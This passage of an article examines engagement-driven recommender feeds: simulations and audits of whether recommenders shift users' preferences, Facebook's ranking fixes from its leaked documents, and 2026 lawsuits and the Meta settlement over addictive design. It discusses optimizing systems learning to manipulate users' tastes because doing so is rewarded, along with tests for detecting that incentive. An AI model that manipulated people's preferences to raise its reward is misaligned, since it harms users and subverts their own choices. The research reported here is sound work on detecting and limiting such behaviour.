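A real company can't observe its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from recorded choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. A penalized system trained on this model still scored far better than an unpenalized one across the three standards combined. But the method requires assuming how preferences lead to choices, and a random feed is a crude stand-in for how people would change on their own. Someone who becomes interested in politics after an election, for example, would not want a system to hold them to their old tastes.

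In all three simulations, the researchers built in a way for recommendations to change the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary training methods can find a rewarded form of manipulation when one is easy to find, but they provide no evidence about how easily a feed can change real people.

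### Audits of YouTube

Much of the evidence about real people concerns whether YouTube leads viewers to increasingly extreme videos. Early research seemed to suggest that it does. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of studies of YouTube's recommendations, found that six of seven studies on extremism implicated the recommender in pathways to extremist content. In one, users could get from a counter-extremism video to an extremist one within two clicks. But the existence of such a path doesn't show how many people follow it or what they would have watched otherwise.

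More recent audits have found that recommendations become only slightly more extreme as a viewer follows them. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used automated accounts and scored videos from −1 (left) to +1 (right). As the accounts followed recommendations, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very right-wing ones. Their recommendations were highly partisan from the start, so the audit is better evidence that YouTube matches people's politics than that it intensifies them.

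In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them consumers of far-right videos, to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

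YouTube's sidebar also adjusted quickly when an account switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from it within about 30 videos, although they lingered on the homepage, especially for accounts with a longer far-right history. If the recommender worked to keep people extreme, it would presumably have kept far-right videos in the sidebar for longer.

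This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing its most partisan viewers further to the extremes in 2021 and 2022, but much weaker evidence about changes in taste. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a viewer's preference as the difference between what the person watched and what an account following recommendations watched. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, this measure would include that taste in the person's own preference. The automated accounts also have no tastes to change. YouTube had substantially changed its recommender in 2019, so the results may not apply to the system Russell was writing about.

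In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that resembled YouTube. After each video, some participants got three recommendations that agreed with it and one that didn't, while others got two of each. The more slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned participants sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and again found little effect.

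The starting video did affect the attitudes of moderates, so the experiments could detect some persuasion. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small group of vulnerable people. Researchers quoted by Paul in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* warned that on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, "even low levels of algorithmic amplification can have damaging consequences."

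### Changes that last

The best evidence that ranking has a lasting effect on people comes from an experiment on X, in which users who turned on the ranked feed became more conservative on some issues and followed more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that these effects were concentrated among Republicans and independents and that Democrats' views hardly changed, but their sample was too small to be sure. If that pattern is real, ranking may mainly have helped people find accounts that already suited them. The experiment did not measure whether people became easier to predict, and it provides no evidence that X's software promoted conservative activists in order to change users.

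Users' behaviour can also change for a long time because the recommender has updated its estimate of them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform's temporary public-good campaign. The campaign increased engagement, and the increase continued after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this mainly to the recommender, which learned from what people did during the campaign and gave more space to different categories of content. The campaign may only have revealed tastes that people already had.

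Any study that followed people's feeds over time would have the same problem, since a narrower feed could mean either that someone's interests had narrowed or that the software had stopped guessing what they might like. Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026) propose in *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* that repeated use can narrow what a feed shows, for instance if the platform optimizes mainly for engagement and people watch passively. But they stress that personalization does not necessarily have this effect, because recommenders can also introduce people to new things.

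Even when the person has changed, their preferences may not have. Suppose someone who used to watch cooking videos now watches several crime videos a day.

| What changed | What happened to this person | How researchers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Discovered a channel they would always have liked | Tell similar people about the channel and see whether they watch it as much |
| Beliefs | Came to think that crime is rising | Give them accurate figures and see whether their interest fades |
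| Habits | Began opening the app whenever they were bored | Remove the prompts to open it, and ask whether they still enjoy the videos |
| Preferences | Came to want frightening videos more than before | Offer them and similar people the same choice of videos, with the same information, months later |

Freitas-Groff explains that an incentive to influence people need not be an incentive to change what they want. For example, a recommender gains from introducing people to a new channel with many follow-up videos, even if their tastes stay the same. Ge and colleagues point out that people may keep checking an app out of habit even as they enjoy it less, in which case heavier use is poor evidence that they have come to like it more.

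These categories overlap in practice. Someone who changes their mind about abortion after watching a series of videos may have learned facts, adopted a moral belief and acquired a taste for the debate, all at once. But Russell's claim is about preferences, and most of the evidence from YouTube and X is about what people watch, what opinions they hold or which accounts they follow.

### How to recognize a shift that happens because it pays

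Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a more formal version of the thought experiment about extreme videos. Their test compares the recommender that training produced with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real one is exploiting its influence over users. The test detects the incentive to change preferences, not harm, so a system that taught people to love chamber music because that led to more listening would also count as exploiting its influence.

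A company could approximate this test by training two long-horizon recommenders on simulated users, whose tastes respond to recommendations in one version and stay fixed in the other. It would then randomly assign real people to the two recommenders for several months, and afterwards offer everyone the same choice of items. Russell's explanation predicts three results:

- The first recommender gives up some clicks early on by showing people things they don't yet like.
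- Its users later choose differently from the other group, and their new tastes are easier to satisfy.
- The extra clicks this produces more than make up for the ones it gave up.

If both recommenders showed people the same extreme videos, the videos' immediate clicks would be enough to explain why they were shown, even if the videos also changed people's tastes.

The early sacrifice would not be enough evidence by itself, because recommenders also show people unpromising items to find out whether they like them, as Spotify's does with new podcasts. This exploration should become rarer as the system learns a user's tastes. Provocation would continue after that, and would target the people it works on.

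The comparison depends on how accurately the simulated users represent real ones, and a model trained on past behaviour could easily confuse a change in someone's tastes with their discovery of something that already suited them. Experiments that separate people's tastes from what they see would help. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment in which some users got recommendations unrelated to their tastes while others kept the usual personalized feed. If researchers later gave both groups the same choices, they could measure whether personalization had changed what people want, but not whether it had done so because the change increased engagement. None of the studies of YouTube or X compared recommenders as Kasirzadeh and Evans's test requires.

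If feeds change users' preferences, the remedy depends on why. If they do it because the change increases later engagement, optimizing over a shorter horizon would remove much of the incentive, unless the company's A/B tests restored it. If the change is a side effect of showing people whatever they will click on now, a shorter horizon would not help. The company would then have to measure how its feed changes people's tastes, as Carroll and colleagues propose, and decide which changes it is willing to cause.

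## How platforms tried to repair the measures they optimize

Platforms have changed what their feeds optimize many times, usually because their own staff could see that the old measure had failed. If engagement is just a badly chosen target, a better one should fix the problem, whereas the slow-failure view predicts that each new measure will eventually fail too.

### From clicks to satisfaction at YouTube

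In a 2021 post about its recommendations, YouTube explained that counting clicks included clicks on videos that disappointed viewers. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on a promising thumbnail, find a person in a bedroom talking about the match, and try another video. In 2012 the company added watch time to the measure, and views immediately fell by 20%. It kept the change, and retention rose in the long run, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms.

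Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube uses a model trained on the answers to predict how everyone else would have rated the videos they watched.

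The repaired measure is therefore another prediction, and possibly a weak one. One platform at the workshop, which Cunningham and colleagues do not name, reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Workshop participants also found it hard to get people to give ratings below four on a five-point scale. How much such a signal improves the feed depends on the weight the platform gives it, and the Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being.

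YouTube acknowledges that some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, a problem that even perfect satisfaction data would not fix. Since 2019 the company has demoted "borderline" videos, which it identifies with software trained on the judgments of human evaluators. YouTube says this cut American watch time from recommendations of such videos by 70%, counting only channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. The demotion probably did what YouTube wanted, but it overrides the satisfaction measure without correcting it.

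### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change is the best-documented repair, thanks to the leaked documents. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced that the feed would favour posts people might want to discuss with friends and show less from publishers and businesses. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. Mosseri also foresaw that some publishers would goad people into commenting, and promised to keep demoting such posts.

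Hagey and Horwitz describe the points Facebook used to measure success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The flaw in this formula is that it scores a quarrel as highly as a conversation. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It received 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, together they would have counted as much as 480,000 likes before the adjustments. Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the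 first half of the year.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from 50% negative to 80% negative. An A/B test would not have detected this shift in tone. Parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own negativity, but Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

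The change worked for the business. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

There is little sign that the change achieved its stated purpose. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group without it for six months. In one test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

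In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Staff later focused on removing the boost for long reshare chains, a change that Zuckerberg declined to extend in 2020.

### The weight on anger

Facebook was slow to correct another weight, although the correction turned out to have no downside. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses the leaked documents to trace how the ranking software weighted emoji reactions.

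| Date | "Love", in likes | "Angry", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

The reasoning in 2017 was that people who choose an emoji have reacted more strongly than those who tap "like". An employee soon warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

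Anger had less influence on the feed as a whole than the article's headline suggests. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Facebook gave the same extra weight to all five new emojis, and the Cato Institute points out that people used "love" far more often than "angry". In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at the original weight, "angry" would have counted for as much as about 2 billion likes, compared with 55 billion for "love". The effect of "angry" was concentrated on the posts that made people angry, which were often the ones Facebook was trying to suppress.

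Staff proposed reducing the weight in July 2019, but at the last minute the company dropped the plan to reduce it worldwide. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, because Facebook did not want to distinguish between emotions. Some staff argued that posts provoking anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments.

Facebook waited 14 months before setting the weight to zero. After the change, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, with no measurable drop in their activity.

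The documents also describe a repair that failed because of the scoring system's complexity. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which was usually enough to push it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and a post with that score would still rank first after the score was halved.

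### Repairs that reduced use

Facebook also tried to measure harm by asking users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that posts seen by many people were more likely to be judged bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would judge bad, and demoted those posts. Users then saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often.

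According to an internal summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The team tried again, demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce their use of the site, and Facebook approved it.

A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never made a decision about the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, written after the 2021 leaks, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking. He argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks worse than the problem, so rejecting them does not mean ignoring the research. This is fair in general, and outsiders see only the documents that leaked. But Clegg did not explain why Facebook rejected any particular fix, and the internal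 summary leaves little doubt about why the team weakened this one.

Facebook staff also built a tool to demote "hate bait", posts that break no rules but attract hateful comments. According to two people who knew of the discussions, Facebook used it only in groups because applying it to pages would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that account. He said the tool could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that people could sabotage a page by filling it with abuse.

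A year later, Facebook accepted lower usage to make a much larger change. In *Political Content in Feeds*, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, and Facebook adopted the approach worldwide in July 2022. Facebook had removed those predictions from the ranking of such posts altogether, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*. In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board had also chosen the most drastic option, demoting sensitive topics as far as possible.

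Critics had wanted Facebook to make a change like this for years, but the results were poor. Views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of less trusted ones, and complaints about misinformation rose. The share of American users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60%. According to an internal presentation, most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, but were bothered by divisiveness and misinformation. Facebook had used the amount of politics in the feed as a proxy for how nasty it was.

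The Washington Times (2023) reported that Meta had softened the plan by January 2023. In September 2024, Meta introduced a setting that let people see more political content than the default showed. By May 2025, the company described the setting as a way to see less, so the default had apparently reversed.

### When quality pays

Some repairs seem to reduce engagement only because companies stop measuring too soon. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed several quality signals from some people's feeds, including those that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these people were more active than everyone else, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

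YouTube saw the same pattern when it demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. A company that followed this routine strictly would have rejected both repairs and missed the later gains.

The interests of platforms and users therefore overlap more than short tests suggest. How much more is hard to know, since companies have good reason to publicize cases where doing the right thing paid off. Longer measurement can also reveal drawbacks, as when Pinterest's penalty for quickly abandoned posts helped at first but then put off its less regular users. The workshop participants also had strong evidence that engagement-based ranking raises retention. Twitter kept some users on a chronological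 feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

Several other signals have improved what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Predicting dislikes from clicks on the small "X" that hides a post reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Facebook also found that comments were more respectful when they attracted engagement from people with different political views.

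Survey results depend on which question is asked. "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" can get quite different answers. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey mainly gave the company a more acceptable reason to demote posts it already wanted to demote.

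It is also unclear whether ranking by survey answers keeps users coming back. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence. YouTube remains committed to the approach. In 2025 its representative Beaupré said the company tries to learn how viewers feel as well as what they do, according to Search Engine Journal.

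Broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization are much harder to improve, or at least to measure. Ranking changes typically shift them by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. One platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but could not measurably make people happier, and concluded that "a narrow scope works." Academic trials that reorder feeds have had some success in reducing hostility between political parties, a similarly narrow target.

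### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

A repair can also fail because the recommender learns from people's reactions to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a public-good campaign to get people to go to bed. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record friendly clips telling viewers that it was late. For a random tenth of its users, the platform added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 am. The bonus ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

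The researchers followed 200,000 people, half of them from the group with the bonus. About 18% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During the week of the campaign, the bonus group's use of the app between 1 and 5 am was 14.75% higher than the other group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, long after the bonus had ended, its night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

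The proposed explanation is that the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked, and had little data to correct this because it rarely showed them any. The reminders produced new data, and the recommender shifted the campaign group's feeds towards categories that celebrity fans tend to see, such as games and anime, and away from books and news. The group's viewing of live streams, which the bonus did not affect, stayed the same.

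People also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category, not just those related to celebrities. The researchers attribute this to better matching within each category, but cannot rule out that the clips simply made people like the app more. The results also imply that a single clip of less than 30 seconds raised night-time use by 93% among people who saw one because of the bonus, an effect so large that it should be treated with caution until it is replicated. Nobody measured whether the extra viewing left people worse rested or more satisfied.

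The campaign did not change what the platform optimized. Clips of celebrities asking viewers to go to sleep entered the training data like any other video, as something people had or hadn't watched. The platform might have avoided the lasting effect by excluding responses to the clips from training, though the experiment did not test this.

### User controls and teen protections

A platform can let users override the measure instead of repairing it, but most companies at the workshop said that only a few percent of users touched any control beyond choosing whom to follow. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, shows how much the default matters. Only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default.

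Platforms have heavily promoted safety features for teenagers. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) found 352 press releases and blog posts on the subject from YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat between 2019 and 2024. Independent researchers have since tested whether the features work.

In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, and the research centre Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of the 53 safety tools that Meta listed for teenagers on Instagram, according to the campaign group Fairplay. The BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* reports that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed, nine worked with limitations and eight worked well. Béjar and the child-safety groups involved are committed critics of Meta, but Reuters ran its own tests and confirmed some of the findings, including that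 slight variations on banned search terms got around the filters.

A larger audit followed in June 2026. Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested whether 86 child safety features on four platforms worked as described and whether a child could realistically find and use them. Only 35 met both conditions (Duffy, *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*). The failure rate ranged from 50% on TikTok to 73% on Snapchat.

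Some failures were serious. After a test account registered to a minor searched TikTok for material on eating disorders, the app suggested "how to pretend to eat your food". On Snapchat, an adult account could find and message a child's account without restriction. Other changes succeeded, such as Instagram making teenagers' accounts private by default.

The companies largely rejected the findings. Snapchat said many of them came from deliberate attempts to get around its protections, and Meta said the researchers had misrepresented its tools. The audit counted working features as failures if they were hard to find, which makes the total look worse. That standard seems reasonable, though, because fewer than one user in a hundred may turn on a setting that is off by default.

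The tools most closely related to engagement were those meant to curb compulsive use, and only one in three of them succeeded, Northeastern Global News reports. On Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, a teenager could "snooze" the reminder to take a break and go back to scrolling. Meta and YouTube replied that teenagers cannot dismiss limits set by their parents. But parents have to set those limits, and LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* finds that the four largest companies have been moving from protective defaults towards tools of this kind.

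A reminder to take a break also leaves the ranking as it was. A feed that has learned what keeps a particular 14-year-old watching will still be showing it when the reminder goes away. (Changes that courts or legislatures have forced on platforms are a separate matter.)

### Measurement or money

The documented repairs met different obstacles.

| Repair | Outcome | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time added to clicks | Adopted, but counted viewing that people regretted | Measurement |
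| Demoting clickbait and tabloid videos | Adopted; use fell, then rose | Measurement, since short tests show only the loss |
| No weight for angry reactions | Adopted after 14 months at no loss of activity | Reluctance to judge emotions |
| Demoting political posts | Adopted, then softened | Measurement, since quantity was a poor proxy for nastiness |
| Ending the boost for long reshare chains on all topics | Refused in 2020 | Cost to the firm |
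| Strongly demoting posts "bad for the world" | Replaced by a weaker version | Cost to the firm |

The two times Facebook refused a repair because it would reduce use are the strongest evidence that the company knowingly chose engagement over a better feed. But even these decisions involved a measurement problem, since tests miss most of a repair's benefit to society. The loss of use might also have been temporary, as it was with clickbait, in which case Facebook weakened a repair that would eventually have made up for the use it lost.

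There is some evidence for both the slow-failure view and the comparison with an ordinary harmful product. Facebook's 2018 measure went wrong in a new way, and its staff struggled to predict what their own scoring system would do. Yet when they removed the weight on anger, misinformation fell without a drop in use. Companies can evidently repair specific faults that they know how to measure. They have had much less success with aims such as well-being, which was Facebook's stated reason for the 2018 change.

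## Lawsuits and laws against addictive feeds

Courts and legislatures can make Facebook accept fixes that reduce use, which its staff could only propose. In March 2026, American juries found against Meta in two cases and YouTube in one. In August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states at least $12 billion. Several governments have also passed laws on feeds, screen time or age. Most of these measures limit how long young people spend on a feed or who may have an account, and few affect how feeds rank posts.

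### Suing over design instead of content

Two legal protections long made American lawsuits of this kind very hard to win. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. If a user posts a defamatory claim on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The First Amendment protects a publisher's right to choose what to print, and platforms claim the same right over what they show.

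The recent plaintiffs avoided both protections by suing over the design of the product. They argue that a company has a duty to make a reasonably safe app, and that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and late-night notifications can breach this duty whatever the posts happen to be about. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites three earlier decisions that helped to establish this theory:

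- In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim that Snapchat encouraged dangerous behaviour with a filter that displayed the user's speed and a system of rewards for unspecified achievements.
- In 2025, Nevada's Supreme Court allowed a claim that TikTok had designed its app to keep young users on it for as long as possible. The claim concerned TikTok's duty to provide a safe app, not any failure to remove posts.
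- In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the software had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old, who died imitating it. Another federal appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect.

These cases differ in how much the harm depends on content. Snapchat's filter worked without posts from other users, infinite scroll needs posts but not any particular ones, and the claim in *Anderson* was about one specific video.

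Critics of the theory answer that ranking is editorial judgment, like a newspaper editor's decision to put the most gripping story at the top of the front page. In 2019, a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument and held that Facebook was still acting as a publisher when its software matched posts to users. Critics also doubt that anyone can separate design from content. Few people would scroll for hours through posts that didn't interest them, so a complaint about infinite scroll is partly a complaint about the posts. This objection is strong for ranking but much weaker for notifications, because a notification at 2 am can wake a child whatever its content.

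The Supreme Court gave the critics partial support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It said a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show. But it expressly left open the case of a feed that responds only to how users behave. Engagement-based ranking comes close to that description, although real feeds also apply the platform's own standards. For example, YouTube demotes "borderline" videos because it disapproves of them, and X filters out gore.

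The two defences also conflict. A platform that calls its recommendations its own speech has a stronger First Amendment defence but, under the reasoning in *Anderson*, loses Section 230 immunity. If it says it merely passes on what users want, its claim to that immunity is stronger, but its First Amendment defence is weaker. American courts have not agreed on how to resolve this.

### Two verdicts in March 2026

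On March 24, 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law by misrepresenting the risks of its platforms. The jurors estimated that 75,000 people under 18 had used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. They deliberated for less than a day after a trial of nearly seven weeks, according to Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*.

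The next day, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube and awarded $6 million to a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. One campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) said that "Big Tech's free rein to addict and harm children is over."

In June the judge rejected Meta and Google's bid to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube did too.

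The two verdicts give the companies different incentives. Under the Los Angeles theory, a company would have to change its product to avoid the next lawsuit. The New Mexico penalty was for misleading people, so Meta could reduce its exposure to similar penalties by describing the risks honestly, without changing the feed.

### What the New Mexico judge would not order

A judge decided the second phase of the New Mexico case without a jury. The state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that harm a whole community, such as polluting the air. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid agreed on August 6, writing that "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that damage teenagers' health and safety.

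Scientists still dispute how much social media contributed to the decline in adolescent mental health, but the judge did not have to settle that. Under New Mexico law, a cause must contribute significantly to a harm but need not be the only one. Meta pointed out that poverty, violence and other social media companies also affect teenagers in the state. The judge agreed but still held Meta responsible for its part.

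The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme. The judge cut it to five years because a longer one would pay for harms that do not yet exist, and he reduced the amount again because other companies share the blame.

The state had also asked New Mexico's First Judicial District Court to change infinite scroll, autoplay and the recommendation algorithms. The judge agreed that these features contribute to compulsive use, and that algorithmic recommendations can create "harmful feedback loops", but he refused to restrict any of them. He gave three reasons:

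- The features determine how users see other people's posts, so an order to change them might violate the First Amendment and Section 230.
- Only Meta was before the court. Restrictions on one company would damage its business and send teenagers to its competitors, so he thought that rules for the whole industry should come from legislators or regulators.
- The state's proposals for the algorithms were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He compared them to putting a factory into receivership in order to reduce its pollution.

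The last reason matters most for the argument about proxies. A court has to be able to tell whether a company has obeyed its order, and no one had given the judge a measurable standard for a good feed. The limits he did order, such as the hours when Meta may not send notifications, are easy to check. The platforms have much the same difficulty as the court, and they rank by engagement because they can measure it.

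One of his orders does restrict recommendations, by barring Meta from recommending a teenager's account to an adult who has no connection with them. According to an internal Meta document from 2019, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. The order is precise enough for a court to enforce, but Meta's software can still optimize all its other recommendations for engagement.

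Critics of Meta were glad that a court would supervise its reforms but noted that some of the most harmful features would stay (PBS News, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called Section 230 antiquated (News From The States).

### The settlement with 47 states

A larger case ended later that month. Dozens of states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and four of them went to trial first, on August 18, 2026, seeking roughly $200 billion, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Meta, which denies liability, settled in the second week of the trial. The agreement covers 47 states, all but Florida, New Mexico and Texas, along with the District of Columbia and three territories. When the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion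 Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced the agreement on August 26, it still needed court approval, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave that day.

The table compares its main terms for users under 18 with the New Mexico order.

| | New Mexico order | 47-state settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram combined | At most 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent allows more |
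| Night | No push notifications from 10 pm to 7 am | The same, and no access from midnight to 6 am unless a parent allows it |
| School hours | No push notifications from 8 am to 3 pm | The same |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden unless a parent agrees |
| Age checks | Better age prediction; proof of age from suspected under-13s | Checks on all users, with limits on the error rate |
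| Feed | No change to ranking | Option of a chronological feed |

Both sets of rules exempt some notifications from the ban, such as direct messages and security alerts. New Mexico's monthly limit averages three hours a day, so a teenager could spend six hours on Instagram one day and none the next.

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) details the settlement's terms. The two-hour limit doesn't count messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes, so a teenager who has used up the limit on short videos can still watch long ones. To prevent workarounds, Meta may not suggest long videos to someone who has reached the limit, and it must look for other accounts belonging to the same teenager. It must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use.

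The limits work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. If Meta uses an outside company's age checks, the checks are allowed to mistake at most 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Those teenagers could escape the limits without trying. Checking the ages of younger children is harder. The New Mexico judge concluded that he could not order Meta to collect the necessary data, because a federal privacy law restricts what companies may collect from children under 13.

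Meta's settlement payments are small relative to its revenue. The company must pay about $12.2 billion over ten years and may have to pay about $5 billion more. (Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, which PPC Land could not reconcile with the documents.) The guaranteed annual instalments are about $1.17 billion, or 0.6% of the $201 billion in revenue that Meta reported for 2025. Florida's attorney general, whose state did not join the settlement, called it "peanuts" (Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*).

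Only one term of the agreement lets users avoid engagement-based ranking. By late December 2026, Meta must let teenagers choose a chronological feed of the accounts they follow as their default, and parents can choose it for them. Meta must ask teenagers whether they want this feed within ten days of identifying a new teen account and every 90 days after that, unless they turn the reminders off, and it may not preselect either answer. These prompts should work better than a setting that people have to find for themselves, since few do. But the ranked feed remains the default unless a teenager or parent changes it, and the agreement doesn't change what that feed optimizes.

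### A limit that depends on competitors

The settlement tries to address the race between companies that Harris describes. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent rules, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily with an independent audit, Meta's limit will fall to one hour a day on each app and the night block will run from 10 pm to 7 am.

Meta's extra $5 billion also depends on all its competitors accepting the time limits and the most profitable ones paying the states a comparable amount. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, even though that could make it liable for the money. Route Fifty's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety* (2026) quotes Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, as saying that changes are needed across the industry to have an impact. Meta may also have an interest in placing the same restrictions on its rivals.

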